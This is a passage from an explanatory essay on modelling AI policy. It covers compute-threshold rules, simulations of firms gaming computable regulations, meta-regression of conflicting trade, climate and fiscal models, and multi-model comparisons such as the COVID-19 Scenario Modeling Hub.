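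The US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations ended when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the outgoing administration had published another rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have controlled exports of advanced chips and of some AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. California's legislature passed a bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, but the governor vetoed it. Unlike the federal reporting rule, the bill would have applied only if the training compute cost more than $100 million.

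These changes alter the baseline as well as the policy. Suppose a reporting duty lowers some risk by 2 points, and a licensing law that includes the same duty lowers it by 10. A 2024 US study that uses current policy as its baseline would estimate that licensing lowers the risk by 8 points. In 2026, the same model would estimate 10 points, because the reporting duty is no longer in force. Pooling the two results would treat a change in American law as a difference between studies.

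How companies respond to a rule depends partly on how long they expect it to last. Lucas noted that people react differently to a tax they know is temporary, and he thought economists could predict responses only when rule changes were clearly announced and well understood. A developer that expects the next government to withdraw a threshold has less reason to reorganise its training runs around it. Evidence from a short-lived rule may therefore be of little use for predicting the effects of a lasting one.

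### Firms that learn where the line is

A few modelers have tried to represent such responses. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated firms that learn how close they can get to a legal limit, to study what happens when a regulator makes a rule "computable", meaning that firms can check by machine whether they comply. The simulation isn't about AI developers, but a compute threshold has much the same property, since developers can estimate their training compute before they start.

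Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. In every period, a firm chooses one of seven strategies, which range from exceeding the requirements to openly breaking them. Firms learn by a method called Q-learning. A firm keeps a table with an estimated value for each strategy in each situation, and after using a strategy it updates the entry:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value next period − old value)

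In this standard formula, α is the speed of learning and γ is the weight on future rewards. The reward is profit minus expected penalties and the costs of compliance, adjustment and lost reputation. Firms also copy profitable rivals, and do so more readily when the rule is more computable.

The simulation compares five sets of rules. Two are fixed, one ambiguous and one computable. In the third, the regulator adjusts a computable limit and the audit rate when harm rises or firms seem to gather near the limit. In the fourth, the regulator chooses its adjustments by Q-learning. The fifth adds two protections against gaming to the adjustable rule. It randomises the margin that triggers an audit and intervenes when there are signs of actual harm, while keeping the expected number of audits within the same budget.

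The main measure is the share of firms whose conduct is just inside the limit. The results are averages over 30 runs, using the last 30 percent of each:

| Rules | Firms just inside the limit (percent) | Consumer harm (index) | Rule changes (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous and fixed | 36.7 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Computable and fixed | 41.1 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Computable, with adjustments | 40.9 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
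| Computable, with a learning regulator | 38.2 | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Computable, with protections against gaming | 38.0 | 0.177 | 0.200 |

A static model would not show the rise in harm from the first row to the second, because firms in such a model don't respond to a clearer rule. Adjusting the limit lowers harm a little but has no reliable effect on clustering, since many firms move to the new limit. The learning regulator does better on both measures but makes far more rule changes.

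The protections against gaming lower harm by 0.025 compared with fixed computable rules. Most of that reduction comes from intervening when there are signs of harm. Harm rises to 0.197 without these interventions, compared with 0.179 without the randomised audits. Raising the audit rate from 12 to 16 percent without either protection leaves harm at 0.196.

However, the conclusion depends on the baseline. The best computable design produces slightly more harm and clustering than the ambiguous rules do. In this simulation, the protections against gaming mostly undo damage that computability caused.

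Some of that damage follows directly from the model's assumptions. In the model, computability clarifies the limit, but it also speeds up firms' adjustment, encourages imitation and changes how much harm loopholes cause. In a smaller set of runs where computability only made the enforcement signal more precise, harm was 0.179, compared with 0.201 when all of its effects operated. The clustering finding also depends on how wide a band counts as "just inside" the limit. If the band is nearly twice as wide, the protections no longer reduce clustering.

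Xufeng He presents the results as a demonstration of a mechanism, not as estimates for any industry. The simulated firms break the law often, which is one reason for caution in applying the results to AI. Even in a variant with higher penalties, the rate of open noncompliance under fixed computable rules is 48.5 percent, which seems high for a handful of large, closely watched developers.

### When regulation is an outcome

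In the system dynamics model of pausing AI, regulation responds to public grievance about harm from AI. Lobbying and delays weaken the response at each step, and AI capability levels off only if new limits arrive fast enough.

One pair of equations that behaves this way makes capability grow at a rate of a × gap and limits at a rate of c × gap, where the gap is capability minus limits. If capability starts at 1 and limits at 0, capability eventually levels off at

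1 + a/(c − a)

as long as c is greater than a. With a at 0.5, capability levels off at 2 if c is 1, and at 11 if c is 0.55. If c is 0.5 or less, it never levels off.

Regulation arises within the model, so an analyst can't find a policy effect by comparing runs with and without it. The analyst can instead change something that affects the response, such as how quickly a government learns about incidents. Suppose a transparency law raises c by 0.05. If c starts at 0.55, the final level of capability falls from 11 to 6. If c starts at 1, capability falls only from 2 to about 1.9. The average of those two effects would be a poor guide in either case.

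The loop also implies that a safety measure could weaken later regulation. If the measure prevented small incidents but not large ones, there would be less grievance and so less pressure for limits.

The model's output is weak evidence for any of these effects. Its modellers put capability and harm on scales from 0 to 1 and replaced sudden incidents with a smooth average rate. They also reconsidered the model's logic when an outcome seemed implausible, so a plausible result partly reflects what they already believed.

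### The case for simulating adaptation

Paz, who wants governments to test AI rules in simulations before adopting them, expects companies to meet the rules by reorganising. They might rename a high-risk system, split it into parts that each fall outside the definition, or pass the risky function to another company. Compliance records would then improve while the harm continued elsewhere. A simulation might reveal early that companies have an incentive to split systems, so that the regulator could assess whole systems instead of parts.

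The empirical support in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) comes from Paz's studies of why engineering students drop out of the National University of Tucumán in Argentina. Students there must complete enough courses to keep full enrolment rights. Statistical analysis of their records indicated that losing those rights increased dropout by more than their academic performance would explain, so the rule itself apparently did harm.

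Paz also built an agent-based model of the students and tested reforms in it. Better teaching and looser enrolment rules each had modest effects under the existing curriculum, in which the longest chain of required courses has 14 links. They worked much better when the simulated university shortened these chains. Some combinations of reforms kept struggling students enrolled for longer without reducing dropout.

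Pooling AI policy results could mislead, because the effect of a fine or an audit may depend on the other rules in force. If it does, studies of the same instrument under different laws would disagree even if all of them were right.

Paz's university study is weak evidence about AI companies. The finding about enrolment rights comes from data on real students, but the side effects of combined reforms appeared only in the simulation. Universities also have records of many students making similar choices, whereas only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and they keep much of their data private. Those companies can also lobby to change the rules. Paz acknowledges that his evidence comes from one university, that nobody has implemented his framework for AI, and that he designed both the education model and the framework.

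### The cost of modelling adaptation

An adaptive model needs numbers that a static one does not. In Xufeng He's simulation, each of the seven strategies has eight settings, such as its cost, its harm and how quickly a firm can switch to it. None of these 56 values comes from data on a real industry. The broadest sensitivity test varied seven other settings, including learning speed and imitation strength. Modellers who use language models as agents don't have to specify such values, but they still rely on the assumptions about companies that the language model has learned.

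A model that removes a bias can still be less accurate overall if it needs more unmeasured inputs. In the earlier example, a static model with a bias of 10 and an independent error of 4 had a typical error of 10.8. Suppose an adaptive model has no bias, but its extra inputs raise its error to 12. Someone who could use only one model would do slightly better with the static one.

Averaging can reverse static models' advantage. If 16 adaptive models have independent errors, their average has a typical error of 12/√16, or 3, compared with 10.05 for the average of 16 static models. But modellers often borrow behavioural assumptions from one another. If the errors of any two adaptive models have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of their average rises to 10.8, which is larger than that of the static average. Adaptive models are therefore most worth pooling when their assumptions about firms'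 behaviour come from different evidence.

Data on how firms actually respond would help more than further models. Xufeng He suggests checking whether firms cluster near a legal limit after a regulator makes it machine-readable. For AI, researchers could compare the number of models trained with just under and just over 10²⁵ FLOP before and after the EU duties began. The available compute estimates may be too rough for this, since Epoch AI often has to infer them from benchmark scores. The Commission's records would not show the models below the threshold, because providers have to notify it only about models that meet it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions proposals to monitor compute use below a threshold to detect evasion. Such monitoring would also give modellers a measured response to use in their estimates.

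## Can regression explain why models disagree?

Economists who simulate trade policy also get conflicting results from different models. *An Econometric Model of CGE Simulations* (Hess 2005) compared projections for the Doha Round, a series of world trade negotiations that began in 2001. The projections came from computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, which simulate how all the markets in an economy adjust together. The projected gain from freeing all trade ranged from $78 billion to $1,857 billion. Some simulations of removing every barrier to farm trade projected about half the gain that others projected from removing only 50 percent of the barriers.

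Meta-regression treats such differences as something to explain. An analyst records the features of each simulation, such as the size of the tariff cut and the type of model, and estimates how the result changes with each one:

result = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is a feature, and its β is the change in the result that goes with one more unit of that feature if the others stay the same. For a yes-or-no feature, x is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

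### How the trade study worked

Hess and von Cramon-Taubadel (2008), in *Agricultural Trade Policy Modelling*, applied this method to 110 studies of the Doha Round. Their general equation is

I = f(MC, LE, DB, RC, u)

I is the simulated impact, measured as the change in a country's economic welfare in millions of dollars. MC stands for the model's characteristics, LE for the liberalisation experiment (the policy), DB for the database and RC for the research context, such as whether the study went through peer review. The last term, u, is the part of the impact the others don't explain.

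The researchers began with more than 1,200 simulations. They excluded those that repeated earlier results, lacked numbers, measured something other than welfare or came with no information about the model. That left 230 studies from 1994 to 2006. About 60 of these concerned other subjects, such as regional trade agreements. About 60 more, or about a third of the relevant studies, were unusable because they did not describe their models or policies in enough detail.

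Each observation is the projected effect of one policy scenario on one country or region. The 110 studies supplied 5,835 observations, an average of 53 each, though some supplied only one. To give every study the same weight, Hess and von Cramon-Taubadel divided each observation by the number its study supplied. This stops a study with many countries from dominating but does not correct for studies that share equations or data.

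They also needed a common measure of the policy, because a 20 percent tariff cut can be a large change in one market and a trivial one in another. For each simulation they calculated

change in protection = value of production × tariff rate × percentage cut

If a region produces $10 billion of oilseeds behind a 10 percent tariff, a 20 percent cut in that tariff counts as a $200 million change.

### What explained the differences

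The regression explained 55.7 percent of the variation in projected gains (R² = 0.557). Some of this reflects differences between economies, because the regression also includes 339 variables that identify the country or region. Versions without the equal weights explained between 24 and 47 percent.

Many trade modellers use a database called GTAP, and the version they used made a large difference. Simulations that used version 6 projected gains about $7.5 billion lower for each country or region than those that used version 3. Models that divided the economy into more sectors projected larger gains, by about $400 million per extra sector. Projected gains were also $3.4 billion higher when modellers reported adjusting the elasticities, the numbers that determine how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices. Hess and von Cramon-Taubadel suggest that these modellers may have thought the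 standard values were too low.

The size of the tariff cut had a less certain effect. The central estimate is a gain of $45,400 for every $1 million of protection removed, but the standard error implies a 95 percent interval from a loss of about $11,000 to a gain of about $102,000. The size of a simulated tariff cut alone was therefore of little use for predicting the projected gain.

The year of publication, the number of authors and peer review had no significant effect, but that does not rule out bias. Hess and von Cramon-Taubadel think that authors who want a large or small result choose model features that will produce it, so the regression attributes the effect of their aims to the features.

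### Features that work together

Most of the variables in the trade study record only whether a model has a feature. Hess and von Cramon-Taubadel used 20 yes-or-no variables for combinations of model characteristics, such as a multi-country model in which capital accumulates over time. Such variables can capture interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, only crudely.

To measure interactions better, the researchers generated their own data. They took one model of the wheat trade and one of the Canadian economy, drew tariffs, elasticities and other inputs at random, and ran each model about 10,000 times. They then fitted regressions to the results. This is called response surface analysis, and its advantage over a literature review is that the analyst knows every input exactly. The share of variation explained depended on what the regression allowed for:

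| Regression | Wheat trade model (percent) | Model of Canada (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate straight-line effects | 77 | 49 |
| Separate curved effects | 79 | 55 |
| Interactions added | 87 | 80 |

Adding interaction terms to the regression helped a lot, especially for the model of a whole economy, while curved terms made little difference. In that model, the benefit of a tariff cut depends on how easily people can switch between domestic and foreign goods, so no single number describes the cut's effect.

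The two causes of racing in Gan's model interact in a similar way. Making labs count all the danger they create would lower the 75 percent risk of catastrophe by 42 percentage points, and ending the contest for the prize would lower it by 63. Adding the reductions would give an impossible risk of −30 percent, whereas the model gives 5.8 percent with both changes. An analyst could avoid most of this error by assuming that each change multiplies the total hazard by a fixed factor, which predicts a risk of about 3.6 percent.

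Hess and von Cramon-Taubadel also put the runs from both trade models into one regression, which explained 78 percent of the variation. After allowing for the recorded inputs, the estimated gain to consumers was $4.7 billion larger in the wheat model. That figure doesn't show why the models differ, and the two models cover different markets and define consumers' gains differently.

### From an explanation to a best estimate

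Once a regression has linked results to assumptions, an analyst can enter preferred assumptions and get a predicted result. Researchers in other fields have disagreed about whether to do this.

In *The Costs of Climate Protection* (1997), Repetto and Austin regressed the projected change in national output on 11 variables, using 162 runs of 16 economic models of carbon emission cuts. The variables included the size of the cut, whether countries could trade emissions, whether governments used carbon tax revenue to lower other taxes, and whether the model counted the benefits of cleaner air. The regression explained 83 percent of the variation in the projections. They concluded that with "reasonable choices" about eight key assumptions, large cuts would cost little or even raise output. WRI, the environmental research institute that published the study, presented this as a case for particular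 policies, including changes to the tax system.

Fischer and Morgenstern (2003), in *Carbon Abatement Costs*, objected that Repetto and Austin had treated all 162 runs as independent. One model supplied as many as 24 runs and another only three. Runs from the same model tend to be high or low together, so the regression's standard errors were too small. Its R² also did not show that the preferred assumptions were correct, since the same equation would predict high costs from pessimistic ones.

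*What fiscal policy is most effective?* (Gechert, 2013) analysed 1,063 estimates of the fiscal multiplier, the change in national output for each dollar of extra government spending or lower taxes. The estimates came from 104 studies. About half of the estimates came from simulation models and the rest from statistical studies of past data. A regression on the type of policy, the kind of model and the way each study calculated its result explained 41 percent of the variation in the estimates.

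Gechert states that his method cannot find the true multiplier. For general government spending, his regression gives 0.73 for one kind of statistical model and 0.14 for a real business cycle model, in which private spending tends to fall when public spending rises. He has more confidence in comparisons between policies. Per dollar, public investment raises output by about $0.60 more than general spending does, and tax cuts and transfers to households raise it by $0.30 to $0.40 less.

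Even such a ranking may hold only under some conditions. VoxEU's *Fiscal multipliers and Eurozone consolidation* reports a meta-analysis in which the multiplier for general spending is 0.6 to 0.8 higher during a downturn, and transfers go from the second least effective kind of spending to the most effective. An analyst who left out the state of the economy would mistake a real difference in the policy's effect for disagreement between models.

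*Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious of these syntheses. The social cost of carbon is the total harm, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The paper compiles 1,823 estimates from 147 studies and records 31 features of each. Some very high estimates raised the mean to $132, while the median was $39.

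Discounting, which makes future harm count for less than present harm, accounted for 25 percent of the variation that the team's regression explained. Another 24 percent came from the choice of model and the treatment of uncertainty about models. These are shares of the explained variation, so they do not show how much the regression left unexplained.

Moore and colleagues then asked the researchers who wrote the 147 studies which features make an estimate better. Of 176 researchers, 48 gave complete answers. Their answers implied that models that better represent the climate system should get 69 percent of the weight, though such models made up only 23 percent of the literature. The team reweighted the published estimates to match these views and those in an earlier survey of experts on discount rates.

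The simplest reweighting is like averaging Gan's two calibrations, with each weighted by how likely it seems. If nine of ten published models projected an effect of 21 points and one projected 69, the plain mean would be 25.8. If experts considered the two sets of assumptions equally likely, the reweighted mean would still be 45.

Moore and colleagues had 31 features, so they used a more elaborate method, a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that sort the estimates into groups by their features. For each combination of features that the experts favoured, they used every tree to find a group of published estimates that roughly match it. The resulting distribution has a mean of $283 and a 90 percent range from $32 to $874.

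The team presents this as a better estimate than the plain average of the literature, but it depends heavily on the technique. When the researchers combined the experts' views with regression coefficients instead, the mean was $633. They consider that version less able to capture interactions, though the random forest can't predict results for combinations that nobody has published. The surveyed authors' own best estimates averaged $142.

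### Coding the AI policy models

A meta-regression of AI policy models would start with a table like the trade researchers' database. At a minimum, an analyst would record the policy instrument, its strictness, the number of competing firms, the disaster risk without the policy, the time horizon and the source of the calibration. The outcome belongs in the table too, because only results with a common outcome can go into one regression. Three of the models would look like this:

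| Variable | Gan's common speed rule | Han and colleagues' sanctions | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Probability of catastrophe | Frequency of unsafe play | Number of AI models |
| Instrument | Shared limit on research | Punishment by a rival | Compute threshold |
| Strictness | Research gets 0.06 percent of compute | Violator loses 75 percent of its speed | 10²⁶ FLOP |
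| Number of firms | 3 | 2 in each race | Not modelled |
| Disaster risk | 75 percent | Many values tried | Not modelled |
| Horizon | 18 months at full speed | 100 rounds with no dates | End of 2028 |
| Source of calibration | AI Futures Project's example | Modellers' assumptions | Epoch AI's database |

Strictness would be the hardest variable to code. The trade researchers could express every tariff cut in dollars. For fines, an analyst could use the expected penalty as a share of what a developer gains by cutting corners:

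strictness = chance of detection × fine ÷ gain from cutting corners

A fine of $100 million with a 60 percent chance of detection has a strictness of 6 percent if cutting corners is worth $1 billion. The same formula could cover audits that lead to fines. It does not work for Gan's speed rule, which every lab obeys by assumption, or for a compute threshold whose legal duties the model leaves out. Those instruments would need their own measures, such as months of delay, and the regression would have to estimate a separate effect of strictness for each.

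Disaster risk would need two columns, one for a catastrophe that affects everyone, as in Gan's model, and one for a careless developer's own losses, as in the race game.

The analyst should also record whether firms in the model adapt to the policy, and who paid for the work. *Biases in Fiscal Multiplier Estimates* (2019) sets out a regression for testing suspected sources of bias in Gechert's collection of multipliers. The regression includes a measure of the suspected source and controls for the model, the type of policy and the country. AI companies, their critics and governments all have an interest in what policy models project, so a similar test would be worth running once there are enough models.

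### Too few models

The AI policy models described so far come from about 20 papers, and there are certainly others. The trade study used 20 variables for model characteristics alone, but it had 110 studies, more than five for each variable. With that many variables, the AI policy papers described here would provide only about one per variable.

Even a much simpler regression would need more data than the AI literature provides. Six instruments require five yes-or-no variables, since the sixth serves as the comparison. Strictness, number of firms, disaster risk and horizon require one variable each. Three types of calibration source require two more, and the constant β₀ brings the total to 12 coefficients. About half of the 20 papers use either Gan's equations or the 2019 race game, which leaves roughly a dozen distinct models. A regression with 12 coefficients can normally fit any 12 observations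 perfectly, so its R² would be 100 percent even if the results were random numbers.

Requiring a common outcome makes the shortage worse. Of the papers described, only Gan's four related ones project a probability of catastrophe, and most of those that measure safe play use the race game. Because the kind of model hardly varies within each group, an analyst can't estimate its effect on the results.

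Even a comparison across the groups would not separate the effect of a policy from the effect of the model. In an invented example, model A projects that a speed limit lowers risk by 60 points, and model B projects that fines lower it by 20. The speed limit may be better by 40 points, or the policies may be equally good and model A may project larger reductions. Any split of the 40 points between policy and model fits the data equally well. More runs, however many, would not help unless they included fines in model A or a speed limit in model B.

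Climate economists have shown that a regression on a few models can be misleading. Fischer and Morgenstern tried to explain why models gave different costs for meeting the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Estimates for the United States ranged from $44 to $227 per metric ton of carbon. Their US regression covered 11 models at three emissions targets each, so it had 33 observations but only 11 sets of model features. It used seven features and explained 96 percent of the variation.

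One feature was whether technological progress in the model responds to climate policy. Economists expect such a response to lower costs, but the coefficient implies that it multiplies them by about 17, when the estimates span only a fivefold range. Only one of the 11 models had this feature, and it happened to project some of the highest costs. Fischer and Morgenstern recognised that the variable merely identified that model. They also had too few observations to include interactions.

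Hess's comparison of trade models had 719 observations from only 11 studies, and he warned that the small sample limited any general conclusion. The later analysis of 110 studies was possible because trade economists had spent more than a decade simulating similar policies with a common measure of welfare.

### What researchers could do now

Comparisons within papers do not require a large literature. Moore and colleagues recorded cases where a study reported results with and without a particular feature. Everything else in the model stays the same, so the difference is the feature's effect in that model. AI papers already contain such pairs. In Gan's model, for example, assuming the lower full-speed risk shrinks the effect of the common rule by 70 percent, although his recalibration also changes other parameters. An analyst could collect proportional changes like this from many papers even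 when their outcomes differ, though a 70 percent change in a welfare index may not matter as much as a 70 percent change in risk.

Response surface analysis is also feasible. Trying every combination of three values for ten inputs takes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, runs. Hess and von Cramon-Taubadel calculated that this would occupy one computer for about 82 days at two minutes a run. They used Latin hypercube sampling instead, which spreads a smaller number of runs evenly over the range of each input. The race game and Gan's equations are small enough that researchers could probably run each one thousands of times. The regressions would show which inputs most affect each model's results and which ones interact. To compare the models, their owners would have to agree on common policies and outcomes in advance.

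Modellers could make a later meta-regression easier by publishing their code and every parameter value with its source. The trade researchers couldn't recover this information for about 60 studies, some more than ten years old.

### Influential assumptions and true ones

With enough good models, a regression can identify which assumptions affect the results, but not which assumptions are true. The trade study found that newer versions of the GTAP database gave smaller gains. Economists have a good reason to prefer version 6 to earlier versions, because it was the first to use the tariffs that countries actually applied, but they know this from how researchers built the database, not from the regression. If errors in version 6 had reduced the gains by the same amount, the regression would have produced the same coefficient.

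A regression also can't estimate the effect of an assumption that all the models share, because the assumption doesn't vary between them. An example is the assumption in the race-game papers that careful development is slower.

Choosing "reasonable" values for the variables is harder than Repetto and Austin's phrase suggests, because the variables are of different kinds. Some are choices a government can make, such as how to use carbon tax revenue. Others are facts about the world or value judgements. In AI policy, a government can choose how strict a fine should be but not how dangerous full-speed development is, so an analyst who assumes the danger is low has not found a better policy.

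Researchers could still use a regression to decide which facts to investigate first. If disaster risk explained most of the variation between models and the number of firms explained little, better evidence about risk would do more to settle the disagreement than more detail about the industry. Moore and colleagues filled the remaining gap with expert opinion. AI researchers could do the same, but their experts would be judging quantities that nobody has observed, such as the risk of a full-speed takeoff. A reweighted estimate would then mostly reflect how dangerous those experts think AI is.

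## What does running several models on one scenario add?

In the earlier invented example, model A covered only a speed limit and model B only fines, so a regression could not separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the model. A model comparison supplies the missing runs, because every team runs its own model on the same scenarios. Suppose that model A projects a 45-point reduction in risk for fines, and model B a 35-point reduction for the speed limit:

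| | Speed limit | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 45 |
| Model B | 35 | 20 |

The speed limit is better by 15 points in both models, and model A projects 25 points more than model B for either policy. The two differences add up to the original gap of 40 points.

To get such a table, the teams agree on the policy, the baseline, the time horizon and the outcomes before anyone runs a model. Each team keeps its own assumptions about everything else. If the teams interpret the scenario the same way, any difference in their answers comes from their models. This design does not remove errors that all the models share.

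### Can one model reproduce another?

A comparison of two models is easier to interpret if researchers know that the models give the same result under the same assumptions. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, tested whether this was true of two models of how culture spreads. Axelrod's model is a grid of agents, which could stand for villages, each with several cultural features. At each step, a randomly chosen agent compares one feature with a neighbour. If they match on it, the agent copies another feature on which they differ. Similar neighbours therefore grow more alike, and neighbours with nothing in common never influence each other. The run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, and the researchers then count the remaining cultural regions.

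The other model, Sugarscape, is a much larger artificial society whose agents move, gather food, trade and fight. The researchers switched off most of these activities, gave the agents Axelrod's copying rule and compared the two models in 12 settings. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 11, but on the largest grid Axelrod's model ended with about 16 regions on average and Sugarscape with about nine.

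The cause was apparently a detail the researchers had considered too small to change. Sugarscape activated every agent once before starting again, while Axelrod's model picked an agent at random each time, so some agents acted twice before others acted at all. When Sugarscape also picked agents at random, the two models' results matched in all 12 settings.

The 11 matches out of 12 are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because in five of them both models always ended with a single region. Four others used only ten runs of each model, and small samples make real differences hard to detect. Axtell and colleagues point out that this rewards researchers for running fewer simulations. They suggest reversing the test, so that researchers must show that two distributions differ by no more than a chosen amount.

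They also distinguish three levels of agreement:

- Numerical identity means that the models produce exactly the same numbers, which is unrealistic for models with random elements.
- Distributional equivalence means that a statistical test can't tell the models' distributions of results apart.
- Relational equivalence means that the models show the same pattern, such as an outcome that falls as the population grows.

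Relational equivalence would be enough for many questions about AI policy, such as whether stricter penalties always reduce unsafe work. The two culture models were relationally equivalent even before the correction, since both ended with fewer regions on the largest grid than on the middle-sized one.

Once the models matched, the researchers could change one mechanism at a time. Letting agents move around cut the average number of regions from about 21 to 1.1. The exercise took about 60 hours, excluding the writing. The draft description of Axelrod's model left some questions open, so the researchers had to meet. Two months later, they found another difference they had missed.

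### Six simulators and one hypothesis

A NATO research group planned a joint statistical analysis before it ran its simulations. *International Multi-Experimentation Analysis on C2 Agility* (Alberts, Bernier and Manso, 2013) reports the results. Researchers from five countries used six simulators to test whether military coalitions cope with more situations when they use more networked forms of command. The group defined five approaches to command, from "conflicted", the least networked, to "edge", the most. The researchers tested two to five of these approaches in each simulator, which had its own set of challenges, such as damaged communications, missing organisations or bad weather. The main outcome was an agility score, the share of situations in which the coalition succeeded.

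The simulators gave very different scores for the same approach. For "collaborative", the second most networked approach, the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.89. But in every simulator, a more networked approach did at least as well as a less networked one.

The group combined the results with a mixed model, a regression of the form

score = effect of the approach + effect of the simulator + error

The simulator effect in the mixed model adjusts for some simulators giving every approach higher scores. Most simulators tested only some of the approaches. Only two tested "conflicted", and one of those gave high scores to everything, so the plain average for "conflicted" is 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the more networked "coordinated". The mixed model reverses that order, with scores of 0.09 and 0.20. From the least to the most networked approach, the five adjusted scores are 0.09, 0.14, 0.20, 0.39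 and 0.59. Seven of the ten pairwise differences are statistically significant.

The group also expected coalitions to do better if they could switch between approaches. Switching raised the score by only 0.003 on average, compared with always using the most networked approach available. Alberts and colleagues suspect this was partly because many of the challenges they chose were easier or harder versions of the same problem, so an approach that could handle the hardest version usually handled the rest. A comparison of AI policies could similarly miss the value of combining them if its scenarios differed only in how dangerous AI was.

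The study's design does not fully support its statistical conclusions. *Meta-Analysis of Multiple Simulation-Based Experiments* (Alberts, Bernier and Pearce, 2013) treats the six simulators as a sample from an unlimited population of similar ones. But the group chose simulators it knew about, and three of the six are versions of one program. All six also represent the command approaches according to the same NATO theory, which may explain some of the agreement between their results. The group reconsidered its measures and hypotheses after seeing initial results.

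The two papers also report different scores for one approach in the Italian simulator, 0.13 in one and 0.41 in the other, yet their adjusted averages are identical. Readers would need the results of the individual runs to find out which score is right.

### Projections that researchers could check

Neither of those comparisons tested its models against real events, but researchers could later check the projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) covers the 14 rounds that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks under four scenarios. The scenarios usually combined two possibilities for each of two uncertain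 factors, such as low or high vaccination and a new variant that spread more or less easily.

A projection can be wrong because the model is poor or because the scenario did not come true. To separate these causes, Howerton and colleagues scored only "plausible" scenario-weeks. They dropped all weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant, which happened in half of the rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. For the remaining weeks, they kept the one or two scenarios closest to the actual vaccination rates and variants. This left 31 percent of all scenario-weeks.

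If a model is well calibrated, its 95 percent intervals should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The combined projection fell short of that but did much better than a typical single model:

| Outcome | Combined projection (percent) | Median single model (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79 | 40 |
| Hospital admissions | 80 | 42 |
| Deaths | 78 | 42 |

The combined projection also beat a simple forecast that numbers would stay at their current level. Its error score, which penalises both misses and wide intervals, was 39 to 58 percent lower. It was less useful for predicting turning points. It correctly projected whether numbers would rise, fall or stay flat 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing, and it identified only 24 percent of increases.

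Selecting plausible scenarios did not fully separate model error from scenario error. If the models were good and the selected scenarios were the closest to reality, those scenarios should have given the best projections. They did in only 57 percent of the comparisons, so some projections from the other scenarios were apparently right for the wrong reasons.

Howerton and colleagues did not test whether the projected differences between scenarios, which are the policy effects, were right. The hub's record therefore supports combining models to project what will happen under a known policy, but it is only indirect evidence that the combined models estimate the policy's effect accurately.

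### Two ways to combine distributions

The hub's results also depended on how it combined the teams' projections. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* describes two standard methods. Mixing (the linear opinion pool) averages the models' probabilities for each outcome. Quantile averaging (the Vincent average) averages the models' values at each quantile, so the combined median is the mean of the models' medians.

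Suppose two models project how many points a policy will take off some risk. Model 1 gives a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and model 2 gives one with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2. The variance of an equal mixture is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their means:

(2² + 2²)/2 + [(10 − 20)² + (30 − 20)²]/2 = 4 + 100 = 104

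The mixture therefore has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of √104, or 10.2.

For quantile averaging, let z be the number of standard deviations a quantile lies above the mean. The models' values at that quantile are 10 + 2z and 30 + 2z, which average 20 + 2z. The result is a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, so its spread doesn't reflect the gap between the models' means.

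| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Central 95 percent interval | Probability of an effect between 16 and 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 20 | 10.2 | 6.7 to 33.3 | 0.1 percent |
| Quantile averaging | 20 | 2 | 16.1 to 23.9 | 95 percent |

Quantile averaging assigns a 95 percent probability to a range that is almost impossible under both models. It makes sense if both models are imperfect estimates of the same distribution and the gap between their means is noise, whereas mixing makes sense if they represent different hypotheses, one of which may be right. Mixing suits models of AI policy better because they differ on how developers behave and how dangerous AI is. Readers still need to see the whole distribution, because the mixture's mean of 20 is an effect that neither model predicts.

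From its fourth round, the hub used a form of mixing that leaves out the highest and lowest values. Howerton and colleagues found that this trimmed mixture performed better than ordinary mixing and a version of quantile averaging. Trimming would be riskier for AI policy, because with four models it would leave only two values at each point, and an excluded model might be the only one that represents an important danger.

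### Language models play the trust game

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) is a small comparison of models in AI governance. It had language models play the game between users, developers and regulators that Alalawi and colleagues had analysed with evolutionary game theory, using the same payoffs. In each game, one language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played all three roles as separate agents that could not communicate.

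A safe system is worth 4 to a user, and an unsafe one is worth either 0.8 or −0.4. If the user adopts the system, the developer and the regulator each receive 4. Following the rules reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5, and a punishment reduces it by 1.5. Enforcement reduces the regulator's payoff by either 0.5 or 5. The team also varied the regulator's reward for catching an offender and whether users knew the regulator's record and could act on it.

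These were the main tendencies when the agents played a single round:

| Regulator's record | Cost of enforcement | Evolutionary game theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.5 | Users adopt only if an unsafe system is better than none; regulators enforce only if rewards are high enough | Users mostly refuse, developers vary and regulators often enforce | Similar to GPT-4o |
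| Unknown | 5 | Developers and regulators mostly cut corners | Users mostly refuse, developers vary and regulators often enforce | Users adopt, developers comply and regulators enforce |
| Known | 0.5 | Users adopt, developers comply and regulators enforce | Same as game theory | Users refuse, and developers and regulators cut corners |
| Known | 5 | Cooperation mostly fails | Users adopt, developers comply and regulators enforce | Same as game theory |

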